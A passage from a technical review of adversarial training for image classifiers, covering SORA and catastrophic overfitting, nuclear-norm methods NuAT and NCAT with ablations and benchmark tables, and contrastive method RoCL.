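PertAlign falls when the surface curves. For a small step of size α in direction v, the gradient changes from g to about g + αHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The part of Hv parallel to g only changes the gradient's length, while the part at right angles to g turns it, so

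1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ( length of the part of Hv at right angles to g / length of g )²

In one FGSM run, PertAlign and GradAlign's measure both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues said that PertAlign gives earlier warning than existing indicators, but in this run its advantage over GradAlign's measure was that it required less computation.

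SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let p be the sign of the first gradient, g, and let g′ be the second gradient. Moving along p, the loss initially rises at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute entries of g, written ‖g‖₁. After the step, the rate is p · g′. If the loss is quadratic along this line, its slope changes steadily and reaches zero at

α* = α₀ / (1 − r), with r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

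where α₀ is the distance between the two measurements. In the curved example, the slope is 0.8 at the start and 0.4 after two levels. So r is 0.5 and α* is 2/0.5 = 4, exactly where the loss peaks. FGSM would go twice as far.

The working version is rougher. It fixes α₀ at 0.02 (about 5/255) whatever the size of the actual step, and caps α* at 2ε. Each batch then goes as follows:

1. Add noise between −ε and +ε to every pixel and compute the gradient.
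2. For each colour value of each pixel, draw a step size between 0 and α*, and move by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid pixel range.
3. Update the weights on the perturbed images, and keep the pixel gradient from this pass.
4. Update a running average of r, giving the new value a weight of 0.05, and use it to set α* for the next batch.

The running average mainly reflects the last 20 or so batches. It affects all images in the next batch equally, so the attack on one image does not depend on which other images share its batch. Teymourian and colleagues defended this shared limit by arguing that the collapse affects all images together.

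With a budget of 8 levels, the single-step attacks compare as follows:

| Method | Noise | Step | Clipped to budget | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | none | 8 | not needed | 8 |
| Random start | −8 to 8 | 10 | yes | 8 |
| N-FGSM | −16 to 16 | 8 | no | 24 |
| SORA | −8 to 8 | 0 to α*, at most 16 | no | 24 |

On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues found that α* stayed at its cap except in a few early batches. The adaptive rule therefore did almost nothing there, and SORA amounted to a relative of N-FGSM with random step lengths. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses more easily, α* changed constantly. They removed one part of the method at a time on that data set:

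| Version | Clean | PGD-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 84.69 | 45.56 |
| No random step sizes | 85.67 | 45.35 |
| Clamped step size | 86.82 | 34.08 |
| No adaptive step size | 89.93 | 17.23 |

Adapting the step size mattered most. Drawing a different size for every pixel added only 0.2 points, which is some evidence against the idea that variety within each perturbation prevents the collapse. Variation from batch to batch may still matter, since the adaptive rule produces it. Teymourian and colleagues reported that SORA avoided collapse on all six data sets with the same settings.

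### Disputed causes

Researchers broadly agree that the loss surface bends when training collapses and that single-step attacks then stop being useful. They disagree about what causes this.

Networks may collapse because the perturbation itself helps them find the label during training. Sriramanan and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 92.89% of clean images correctly and 96.94% after an FGSM attack, but none after 500 steps of PGD. The higher accuracy on FGSM images is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops the idea by relating the collapse to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger that someone has hidden in the training data, and treats the training perturbation as the trigger.

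Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, argued that the collapse brings no such reward. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. From one checkpoint to the next, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under the same attack stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

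Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the end, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

Two of Pan's own findings make this hard to accept in full. The effect disappears unless the evaluator first recomputes the network's batch normalisation statistics, so it depends on how the network is measured. The theory also assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan acknowledged that in plain FGSM training, which is what Pan measured, the drift does have one and eventually shifts the average. A preferred direction suggests that something is causing the drift. A nearly constant training loss is also hard to reconcile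 with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse.

Early descriptions may also overstate how suddenly and uniformly the collapse happens. Measuring at finer intervals, Pan found that the directions of the training attack and PGD drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, starting with those whose correct class had the smallest lead. Images failed in a similar order in an independent run, with a rank correlation of 0.48. If the vulnerable images are partly predictable, a single step-size limit for the whole batch, as in SORA, may be too large for some images and unnecessarily small for others.

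## Nuclear-norm adversarial training, 2021 to 2022

Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) uses the same term to couple the images of a batch in both the attack and the loss, whereas feature scattering couples them only in the attack and triplet training only in the loss. NuAT needs just one attack step. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues developed it in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (2021) as a successor to guided adversarial training (GAT), their per-sample method from the year before. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, NuAT reached 49.24% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as ten-step TRADES and two percentage points above GAT.

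GAT penalises the squared change in each image's class probabilities. Sriramanan and colleagues thought this penalty was too severe because it restrains the network's output equally in every direction and so lowers clean accuracy. They wanted to smooth the output only in the directions that need it, and based their new penalty on how the logits of a whole batch change together.

### The nuclear norm

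Perturbing a batch of M images changes each image's N logits, one per class. These changes form an M-by-N matrix A, for example 64 by 10, with one row per image. The singular value decomposition splits A into patterns. Each pattern has a direction in the space of classes, a weight for every image, and a singular value that measures its strength. The nuclear norm, ‖A‖\*, is the sum of the singular values.

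The more familiar Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Here are both norms for two images and two classes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.83 and 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Different directions | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

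The entries are equally large in both cases, so the Frobenius norm is the same, but the nuclear norm is 41% higher when the two images move in different directions. An attack that maximises the nuclear norm therefore gains by moving images in different directions, and training that minimises it penalises such movement. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) noted in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that the nuclear norm is at least the Frobenius norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the rank, the number of non-zero singular values. With ten classes, r is at most 10, so spreading the changes across different directions can multiply the nuclear norm by at most 3.16.

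The squared Frobenius norm of A is the sum of squared gaps that adversarial logit pairing penalises, with one term per image. Replacing it with the nuclear norm makes each image's contribution to the penalty depend on the other images in the batch.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already used the nuclear norm of a batch for a different purpose. In *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, they trained classifiers partly on unlabelled images and maximised the nuclear norm of the batch's predicted probabilities. For two images and two classes, that norm is largest when the network is certain about both images and puts them in different classes. The Frobenius norm is just as large when the network is certain about both but puts them in the same class, so maximising that norm instead can lead a network to neglect rare classes. They also noted that the singular value decomposition used to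 compute the nuclear norm of an M × N matrix takes time proportional to the smaller of M²N and MN², which is negligible compared with the time needed to run the network.

### How one image's gradient depends on the others

Recht and colleagues proved that the nuclear norm is also the solution of a maximisation problem:

‖A‖\* = max over Y of ⟨A, Y⟩, where the largest singular value of Y is at most 1

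Here ⟨A, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If A = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, keeping only the non-zero singular values, then Y = UVᵀ attains the maximum. When A has full rank, no other Y does. The gradient of a maximum with a unique maximiser comes from holding the maximiser fixed and differentiating what remains, so

gradient of ‖A‖\* with respect to A = UVᵀ

Row i of this matrix is the gradient for image i, but U and V come from decomposing the whole batch. Suppose that the first image's logits have changed by (2, 0), and vary only the second image:

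| Change in image 2 | Nuclear norm | Gradient for image 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−3, 2) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |

To increase the norm, the attack should lower image 1's second logit in the middle case and raise it in the last, even though image 1 is the same in both. With the squared Frobenius norm, the gradient for image 1 would be (4, 0) in all three cases.

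Every non-zero singular value of the nuclear norm's gradient, UVᵀ, equals 1, so the gradient acts equally on strong and weak patterns. The gradient of the squared Frobenius norm acts on each pattern in proportion to its strength. If two patterns have singular values of 10 and 0.1, minimizing the squared Frobenius norm shrinks the strong one 100 times as fast as the weak one. Minimizing the nuclear norm shrinks both at the same rate and can reduce the weak one to zero.

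When A does not have full rank, the norm has a kink and no single gradient. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the full set of possible slopes, UVᵀ + W, where W acts only on directions that A leaves unused and has no singular value above 1. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) cites Watson (1992) for the same formula. For example, if the second logits of the two images that both moved by (2, 0) now change by t and −t, the nuclear norm rises from 2.83 to 2.83 + 1.41|t|, whichever image's logit increases. For clean images A is zero and the norm rises whichever way A changes, so an attack has no single gradient to follow. NuAT, like feature scattering and TRADES, must therefore begin with noise.

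### One training update

With X for the clean batch, Y for its labels, Δ for the perturbations and f for the logits, each update goes as follows:

1. Add α or −α to every pixel value at random, with equal probability (Bernoulli noise).
2. Compute the attack loss, which is the cross-entropy of f(X + Δ) plus λ · ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖\*.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
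4. Clip Δ to the budget and the image to the valid pixel range.
5. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy of f(X) plus λ · ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖\*.

In every other batch, step 2 leaves out the nuclear norm, so the attack becomes FGSM from a noisy start, but the penalty in step 5 stays. Sriramanan and colleagues alternated the attacks for variety, as they had in GAT.

The attack and the weight update have similar-looking objectives, but they are not a min-max pair. The attack raises the cross-entropy of the perturbed images, while the weight update lowers cross-entropy only on the clean images, so the perturbed images affect the weights only through the nuclear norm. The logit-pairing network that Engstrom and colleagues broke also combined a clean classification loss with a penalty on logit gaps, so this design needed careful testing.

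The penalty's weight λ rises linearly from zero during training, to 4.5 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In *Supplementary Material* (2021), Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues reported that larger values increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, and that training collapses at 7 or above. The right value should also depend on the batch size M. The cross-entropy is a sum over images, so it grows in proportion to M. If the images keep moving by similar amounts in a similar mix of directions, the nuclear norm grows only with √M, so a batch four times as large would halve the penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy.

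### The evidence for diversity

Sriramanan and colleagues argued that maximising the nuclear norm pushes images towards many wrong classes, while other attacks push them towards the class most easily confused with the correct one. To test this, they attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 by maximising either the nuclear norm or the Frobenius norm, using batches of 100 images from a single class. They then averaged the network's predicted probabilities within each class and used entropy to measure how evenly these were spread over the ten classes. The average entropy was 0.97 for the nuclear norm and 0.87 for the Frobenius norm.

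They did not specify the scale. The predictions under the nuclear norm were almost even, so 1 probably stands for ten equally likely classes, in which case the two scores correspond to about 9.3 and 7.4 equally likely classes. The published prediction counts show the difference more concretely. Out of 1,000 cats, the network mistook 375 for dogs under the Frobenius attack but only 183 under the nuclear-norm attack. The nuclear-norm attack was also stronger. Over nine of the classes, it left 3.9% of the images correctly classified, compared with 21.5%. (The tenth class is dogs, whose counts are identical in both published tables, which looks like a copying error.)

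This is good evidence that the norm has the effect expected from the mathematics, but the test conditions favour it. Under attack, images of one class tend to move towards the same wrong class, so rewarding spread has a large effect. A normal training batch mixes all the classes, and a per-sample attack already moves its images in many directions.

### Does low rank explain the robustness?

The attack increases spread, while training decreases it. Sriramanan and colleagues gave a separate argument for why decreasing it should help. The rank of A is the number of independent patterns in it. They wrote that the nuclear norm is the rank's convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. A function and its convex envelope have the same minimum, so minimising the nuclear norm should also lower the rank. A low rank ties the changes in different classes together, so training on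 one image in a batch would also help with the others and improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The claim about the envelope holds only on a bounded set. The theorem in the supplement covers matrices whose largest singular value is at most some limit r, for which the envelope is ‖A‖\*/r. Recht and colleagues likewise stated the result for matrices of norm at most one. Without a limit, the envelope is zero everywhere, because the rank of A never exceeds ten and a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant. Cui and colleagues could apply the theorem because a matrix of probabilities has a bounded norm, but the theorem does not directly cover logits, which have no fixed bound.

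Even if training kept the logit changes within some limit, the minimum that rank and the nuclear norm share would still be the zero matrix, where the attack changes no logit. Every norm has its minimum there, including the Frobenius norm, so the shared minimum is no reason to prefer the nuclear norm. Training doesn't reach this minimum either, because the cross-entropy on clean images pulls the other way. The nuclear norm's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns is a better reason to expect a low rank. The supplement also makes this point, comparing the nuclear norm to penalties that set small entries of a vector to zero.

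The step from low rank to robustness still needs justification, because the nuclear norm measures the size and spread of the logit changes without regard to the labels. Suppose the first of two images belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. Changes of (2, 0) to the first image's logits and (0, 2) to the second's raise the correct logit of each and do no harm, but the nuclear norm is 4. Changes of (2, 0) to both raise the wrong logit of the second image, but the norm is only 2.83, so the harmless changes get the larger penalty. The attack's cross-entropy term makes such harmless changes unlikely.

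*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* penalizes the nuclear norm of the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. This encourages the outputs to vary in only a few directions around a given input. The penalty's effect on each image is clearer than in NuAT, where each image contributes a single row to the matrix. Low rank in NuAT means that different images respond similarly to their own perturbations, but it doesn't limit the number of directions in which one image is vulnerable.

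Sriramanan and colleagues also found that, in several trained networks, nuclear norms were lower among test images that withstood an attack than among those that did not. The Frobenius norm would probably give the same result, though, because an attack that barely changes the logits rarely changes the prediction.

### What each part contributed

The supplement reports an ablation that removes parts of the method one at a time, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAMA-100 is the 100-step version of the attack that the same group had introduced with GAT.

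| Version | Clean | PGD-100 | GAMA-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 81.01 | 52.93 | 49.46 |
| Nuclear norm in the attack on every batch | 82.46 | 51.90 | 48.37 |
| No nuclear norm in the attack | 83.75 | 49.58 | 47.21 |
| Nuclear norm in the attack only, cross-entropy training | 90.67 | 31.72 | 31.25 |

The nuclear-norm penalty in the training loss matters most. Without it, robust accuracy falls by 18 points, and Sriramanan and colleagues described that version as highly unstable and prone to collapse. Removing the nuclear norm from the attack lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points but raises clean accuracy by 2.7, so some of the difference is a shift along the usual trade-off between the two.

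None of these versions replaces the nuclear norm with the Frobenius norm and keeps everything else the same. That comparison would show what the coupling contributes, as the own-copy version did for feature scattering. GAT comes closest, but it compares probabilities instead of logits and lacks NuAT's learning-rate schedule. NuAT's two-point gain over GAT could come from the norm, the logits or the schedule.

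In the experiments on λ, with the weight in the training loss fixed at 5, training collapsed when the weight in the attack was very low but not when it was higher. Sriramanan and colleagues took this as evidence that the nuclear norm keeps the single-step attack effective. However, the version with no nuclear norm in the attack scored 47.21%, so it evidently did not collapse at the settings used for it.

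### Two steps, averaged weights and a switch

NuAT2 adds a second attack step. The first step uses the full attack loss and the second uses only cross-entropy. Both steps have size ε, and clipping keeps the final perturbation within the budget. Sriramanan and colleagues reasoned that the nuclear norm gives a more reliable direction at the start, while cross-entropy is better at causing a mistake at the end.

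NuAT-WA evaluates an exponential moving average of the weights instead of the latest weights. After each update, the average becomes 0.9998 times its old value plus 0.0002 times the new weights. The average therefore mainly reflects the last 5,000 updates, or six to seven passes through the CIFAR-10 training set with batches of 64.

NuAT2-WA also uses the averaged network during training to compute the first attack step. Sriramanan and colleagues expected this network to have a smoother loss surface and steadier gradients. When they computed both steps on the latest weights instead, accuracy under GAMA-100 fell only from 55.08% to 54.50%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.32% to 83.48%.

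They also copied averaged weights into the latest network a few layers at a time. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 52.10% with none of the averaged weights and 58.05% with all of them. Averaging only the output layer and the last block gave 57.22%, so most of the gain comes from the layers nearest the output.

The hybrid version, NuAT-H, is designed to prevent a collapse before it happens. When a single-step attack becomes too weak, the penalty shrinks and the network can fit the clean images more closely, so the loss on those images drops suddenly. For each batch, the algorithm divides the clean loss by the average over the previous epoch. If the ratio is below a threshold, it attacks that batch with two steps instead of one. With a previous average of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.8, a batch with a clean loss of 0.35 would get two steps, and one with 0.45 would get one.

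The threshold rises during training because collapses are more likely later. In the longest-trained version that Sriramanan and colleagues featured, it rose from 0.9 to 1.1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, ordinary batches often fall below it, so it no longer singles out sudden drops. Batches equivalent to about 32 of the 80 epochs received the two-step attack, so this version is a mixture of NuAT and NuAT2.

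### Results on CIFAR-10

These results are for ResNet-18. WA marks averaged weights, and AWP is adversarial weight perturbation, a multi-step method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

| Training | Attack steps | Clean | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 1 | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| GAT-WA | 1 | 79.47 | 54.37 | 48.28 |
| NuAT | 1 | 81.01 | 52.97 | 49.24 |
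| NuAT-WA | 1 | 82.21 | 53.95 | 50.75 |
| PGD | 10 | 81.12 | 52.89 | 48.75 |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.47 | 52.61 | 49.06 |
| TRADES-WA | 10 | 80.19 | 52.88 | 49.39 |
| AWP | 11 | 81.99 | 55.52 | 51.45 |

NuAT leads TRADES by 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. Several runs of NuAT with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.29 points under GAMA-100, so the two methods perform about equally. The strongest comparison in NuAT's favour uses averaged weights for both methods, and there it leads by 1.4 points in robust accuracy and 2.0 points on clean images.

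NuAT's accuracy was 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-500, a drop about as large as that of TRADES and smaller than that of GAT. PGD training is a much better baseline here than in the GAT paper, probably because this version uses early stopping, and GAT now trails PGD training by 1.5 points.

The WideResNet-34-10 results are less even-handed:

| Training | Attack steps | Clean | AutoAttack |
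| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 1 | 85.17 | 50.12 |
| NuAT | 1 | 85.30 | 50.81 |
| NuAT2 | 2 | 84.76 | 51.27 |
| PGD | 10 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| NuAT-WA | 1 | 85.29 | 53.36 |
| TRADES | 10 | 85.48 | 53.80 |
| NuAT2-WA | 2 | 86.32 | 54.76 |
| NuAT-WA-H, 80 epochs | 1 or 2 | 85.40 | 54.96 |
| AWP | 11 | 85.36 | 56.17 |

Sriramanan and colleagues wrote that NuAT2-WA "amply surpasses" TRADES, and it trained in about a quarter of the time. But NuAT2-WA uses weight averaging and the TRADES network does not. Without averaging, NuAT and NuAT2 fall below both TRADES and PGD training, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Averaging raised NuAT by 2.6 points on this network. If it raised TRADES by one point, NuAT2-WA's lead would disappear. On ResNet-18, averaging raised TRADES by only 0.3 points, so the lead might survive, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

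### Larger images

On ImageNet-100, with a budget of 8/255 and ResNet-18, AutoAttack was sometimes weaker than GAMA-100, so the table includes both:

| Training | Clean | GAMA-100 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 67.98 | 29.30 | 28.92 |
| NuAT | 69.00 | 32.38 | 31.96 |
| NuAT-WA | 68.40 | 33.22 | 33.16 |
| PGD | 68.62 | 32.24 | 32.98 |
| TRADES | 62.88 | 31.44 | 31.66 |
| AWP | 64.84 | 29.58 | 29.16 |

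Under AutoAttack on this data set, plain NuAT was a point behind PGD training and only the averaged version was ahead, by 0.2 points, although Sriramanan and colleagues said that NuAT beat every other method on both attacks. NuAT's clear advantages here are in robustness over GAT and in clean accuracy over TRADES, which it beats by six points. AWP, the best method on CIFAR-10, does worse than PGD training here, so the ranking of methods does not carry over well from one data set to another.

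On the full ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, NuAT reached 60.02% accuracy on clean images and 34.98% under the GAMA attack. Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training reached 56.70% and 27.44%. Averaging the weights raised NuAT's robust accuracy to 35.42%. NuAT's gain over FGSM training is large, but the comparison includes no multi-step method.

### Attacks designed against NuAT

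Feature scattering had looked strong until researchers tested it with better attacks, so the tests in the NuAT supplement matter more than the headline scores. Sriramanan and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that maximises either cross-entropy or a margin loss, plus λ times the nuclear norm of the logit changes, with λ ranging from −5 to 30. The lowest accuracy was 49.97%, with the margin loss, 100 steps and λ = 2. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy slightly further, to 49.24%.

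Large weights on the nuclear norm weakened the shorter attacks. Accuracy under a 20-step attack with the margin loss was 51.17% without the nuclear norm and 65.01% with λ = 30. This makes sense because an attacker gains nothing from pushing the images in different directions, and a direction that is good for the batch may be bad for a particular image.

So the test rules out one adaptive attack, and probably not the one most likely to work. The feature-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues described might do more damage.

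The other checks are more reassuring. On CIFAR-10, extending PGD from 500 to 1,000 steps did not change the accuracy. On 1,000 test images, using 1,000 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy only from 51.30% to 50.60%. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 55.41%, so it was weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected. Feature scattering had failed this last check. On MNIST, however, Square Attack lowered NuAT's accuracy to 93.22%, while the white-box attack GAMA lowered it only to 94.65%. This hints at mild gradient masking, but AutoAttack includes Square Attack and so accounts for it.

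### NCAT and other kinds of perturbation

A budget that caps the change to each pixel covers only one kind of small perturbation. An L1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, and an L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of their squares. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to change 12 of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would give an L1 total of about 96. A network that resists small changes to every value may therefore be vulnerable to large changes to a few, and vice versa.

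Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, extended NuAT to L1 attacks and then to all three kinds at once. They called the result nuclear curriculum adversarial training, or NCAT.

If the loss is linear, the best single step for an L1 attack is to rank the pixel values by the size of their gradients and push each in turn to the end of its range, in the direction of its gradient, until the budget runs out. The attack can't use only the sign of the gradient, because that would spread the budget over every pixel. For example, an attack might have a budget of 1.2 and three pixel values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, in descending order of gradient size, where the first gradient is negative and the other two are positive. The attack moves the first value to 0, which uses 0.7 of the budget, and the second to 1, which uses 0.4. The last 0.1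 moves the third value to 0.3.

Training on L1 attacks collapses easily, in some cases even with ten steps. NuAT collapsed too. In *Supplementary Material*, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi compared several ways of training ResNet-18 with single L1 steps:

| Training | Clean | L1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-style, random start | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| NuAT | 92.8 | 1.2 |
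| NuAT, with early stopping | 81.2 | 36.1 |
| NCAT | 80.6 | 55.5 |

The main change in NCAT is a curriculum in which the attack budget grows linearly from zero to 12 and stays there for the last few epochs. λ grows along with the budget. Five runs with different seeds all avoided collapse. Adding the same curriculum to FGSM-style training only delayed collapse, so the curriculum and the nuclear norm both seem necessary.

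NuAT's failure here weakens the idea that diverse attacks are enough to keep single-step training stable, as Sriramanan and colleagues noted. They also found that the loss surfaces of NuAT and NCAT had almost the same low curvature until NuAT collapsed at about epoch 50, so a smooth loss surface early in training does not guarantee stability later.

To resist L1, L2 and per-pixel attacks, NCAT trains on L1 and per-pixel attacks in alternate batches. It never trains on L2 attacks, because robustness to the other two carries over to them. Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) had already used this approach with multi-step attacks, in a method called E-AT. For fine-tuning, E-AT also tracks the errors under each attack and uses the more damaging one more often.

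The last column of the comparison below counts only images that withstand all three attacks. AVG trains on all three kinds of attack together, MAX trains on whichever is worst for the batch, and MSD trains on a single perturbation that follows the most harmful of the three directions at each step. E-AT's ten steps are for fine-tuning a network that is already robust to one kind of attack.

| Training | Attack steps | Clean | L1 | L2 | Per pixel | All three |
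| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVG | 30 | 84.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 30 | 80.4 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 50 | 81.1 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 10 | 82.2 | 53.6 | 67.5 | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| NCAT | 1 | 80.3 | 46.9 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 42.6 |
| NCAT, larger λ | 1 | 77.5 | 48.4 | 65.7 | 46.1 | 43.7 |

With one step, NCAT comes within 1.4 points of the best method. Raising λ closes most of that gap but lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points. Running all three kinds of single-step attack on every batch took three times as much attack computation and did worse, at 40.4%. The final NCAT networks use averaged weights, which Sriramanan and colleagues considered especially useful when the attack changes from batch to batch.

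NCAT compares less well on a larger network. With WideResNet-28-10, it withstood all three attacks on 44.6% of the images, the lowest score among six methods that train for all three and 2.8 points below MAX. On ImageNet-100, NCAT scored 41.5%, against 37.8% for perceptual adversarial training, a ten-step method that attacks images according to how different they look to a trained network. This result is more impressive because NCAT used a ResNet-18, while perceptual adversarial training used the larger ResNet-50. However, NCAT's clean accuracy was lower, at 63.9% compared with 72.6%.

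## Contrastive losses, sample selection and sample weights, 2020 to 2026

A contrastive loss compares every image in a batch with all the others and needs no class labels. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) used one to build RoCL (robust contrastive learning) in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. To their knowledge, RoCL was the first attempt to train a robust network without labels.

### How RoCL works

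RoCL extends SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by random cropping, flipping and colour changes. The network then learns which views come from the same image. For a view with feature vector z, the loss is

−log( P / (P + N) )

where P is the sum of exp(cos(z, z′)/τ) over the positives, the views that should match z, and N is the same sum over the negatives, which are views of the other images in the batch. Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The vectors have 128 entries and come from a projector, a small two-layer network that sits on top of the main one.

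RoCL adds an attack. Each update goes as follows:

1. Make two views of each image, A and B.
2. Attack view A with PGD, changing its pixels within the budget to increase the contrastive loss. This moves its features away from those of view B and towards those of other images.
3. Update the weights to reduce two contrastive losses. One compares clean view A with two positives, view B and the attacked view. The other, with weight λ, compares the attacked view with view B as its only positive.

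The extra loss in step 3 probably matters because of how the main loss treats its two positives. The pull on each is proportional to exp(cos/τ), so the closer positive gets the stronger pull. With τ = 0.5, if view B has a similarity of 0.9 to view A and the attacked view has a similarity of only 0.1, view B gets 83% of the pull and the attacked view gets 17%, although the attacked view most needs to move. When the attacked view has only one positive, as in the extra loss, that pair gets all of the pull.

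The attack and the training loss both depend on the whole batch, because replacing one image changes the negatives for all the others. The attack on each image compares it with clean views of the other images, so its perturbation does not depend on the perturbations of the others.

Batch size changes the loss as well as its gradient. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8, every negative has a similarity of 0, and τ is 0.5:

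| Negatives | Loss | Pull on the positive, as a share of its maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 99 | 3.04 | 95% |
| 999 | 5.31 | 99.5% |

The pull between two views of an image weakens once they are fairly similar if there are few negatives, but stays near its maximum if there are many. A larger batch is more likely to contain a negative that closely resembles the image, and the loss pushes closer negatives away harder. One with a similarity of 0.6 gets 3.3 times the push of one with a similarity of 0. A larger batch also gives the attack more images to confuse the view with.

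In an evenly mixed CIFAR-10 batch, about a tenth of an image's negatives belong to its own class, so the loss pushes cats away from other cats. Adversarial supervised contrastive learning, a method from 2021, uses class labels to treat other images of the same class as positives and only images of different classes as negatives. This resembles triplet training, except that the loss compares each image with the whole batch instead of one positive and one negative.

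### Robustness after contrastive training

RoCL doesn't train a classifier, so Kim and colleagues discarded the projector, froze the rest of the network and trained a linear layer on its features to predict the classes. They reported robust accuracy comparable to that of TRADES.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) gives AutoAttack figures for RoCL. The linear-layer rows below come from training only that layer on adversarial images, and the other rows from training the whole network on them:

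| Data set | Part trained with labels | PGD-200 | CW-200 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer | 42.58 | 40.21 | 31.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 50.33 | 47.57 | 46.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear layer | 22.59 | 18.99 | 11.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whole network | 27.95 | 23.51 | 22.70 |

With only a linear layer on top, RoCL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it fell by nearly half. PGD had overstated the robustness of the features that RoCL learned without labels. Sriramanan and colleagues measured about 49% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. The settings differ, but the 17-point gap between RoCL and TRADES is too large to call the methods comparable.

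Training the whole network adversarially closed most of the gap, but this training is supervised, so contrastive learning only provides the starting point. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) used its method, ACL, in this way. After contrastive pre-training of a ResNet-18, it added a final layer with all weights set to zero and trained the whole network adversarially for 25 epochs. ACL had higher clean and robust accuracy than Selfie, an earlier pre-training method.

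Later versions did better under AutoAttack. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) introduced AdvCL and reported that it beat RoCL, ACL and supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* changed the contrastive loss again and reached 44.22% with a linear layer and 49.90% after training the whole network. The linear-layer figure is 12 points above RoCL's, so RoCL's weak result does not mean that contrastive features perform poorly in general.

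### Features that several classes share

Contrastive and triplet losses push images of different classes apart in feature space. This could be a mistake if the classes share some robust features. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, and wheels help to distinguish either from a frog.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang measured how much networks use cross-class features. They multiplied each feature in the last layer before the logits by its weight in the correct class's logit, which gives the feature's contribution to that logit. They averaged these contributions over the adversarial test images of each class, then computed the cosine between the averages for every two classes.

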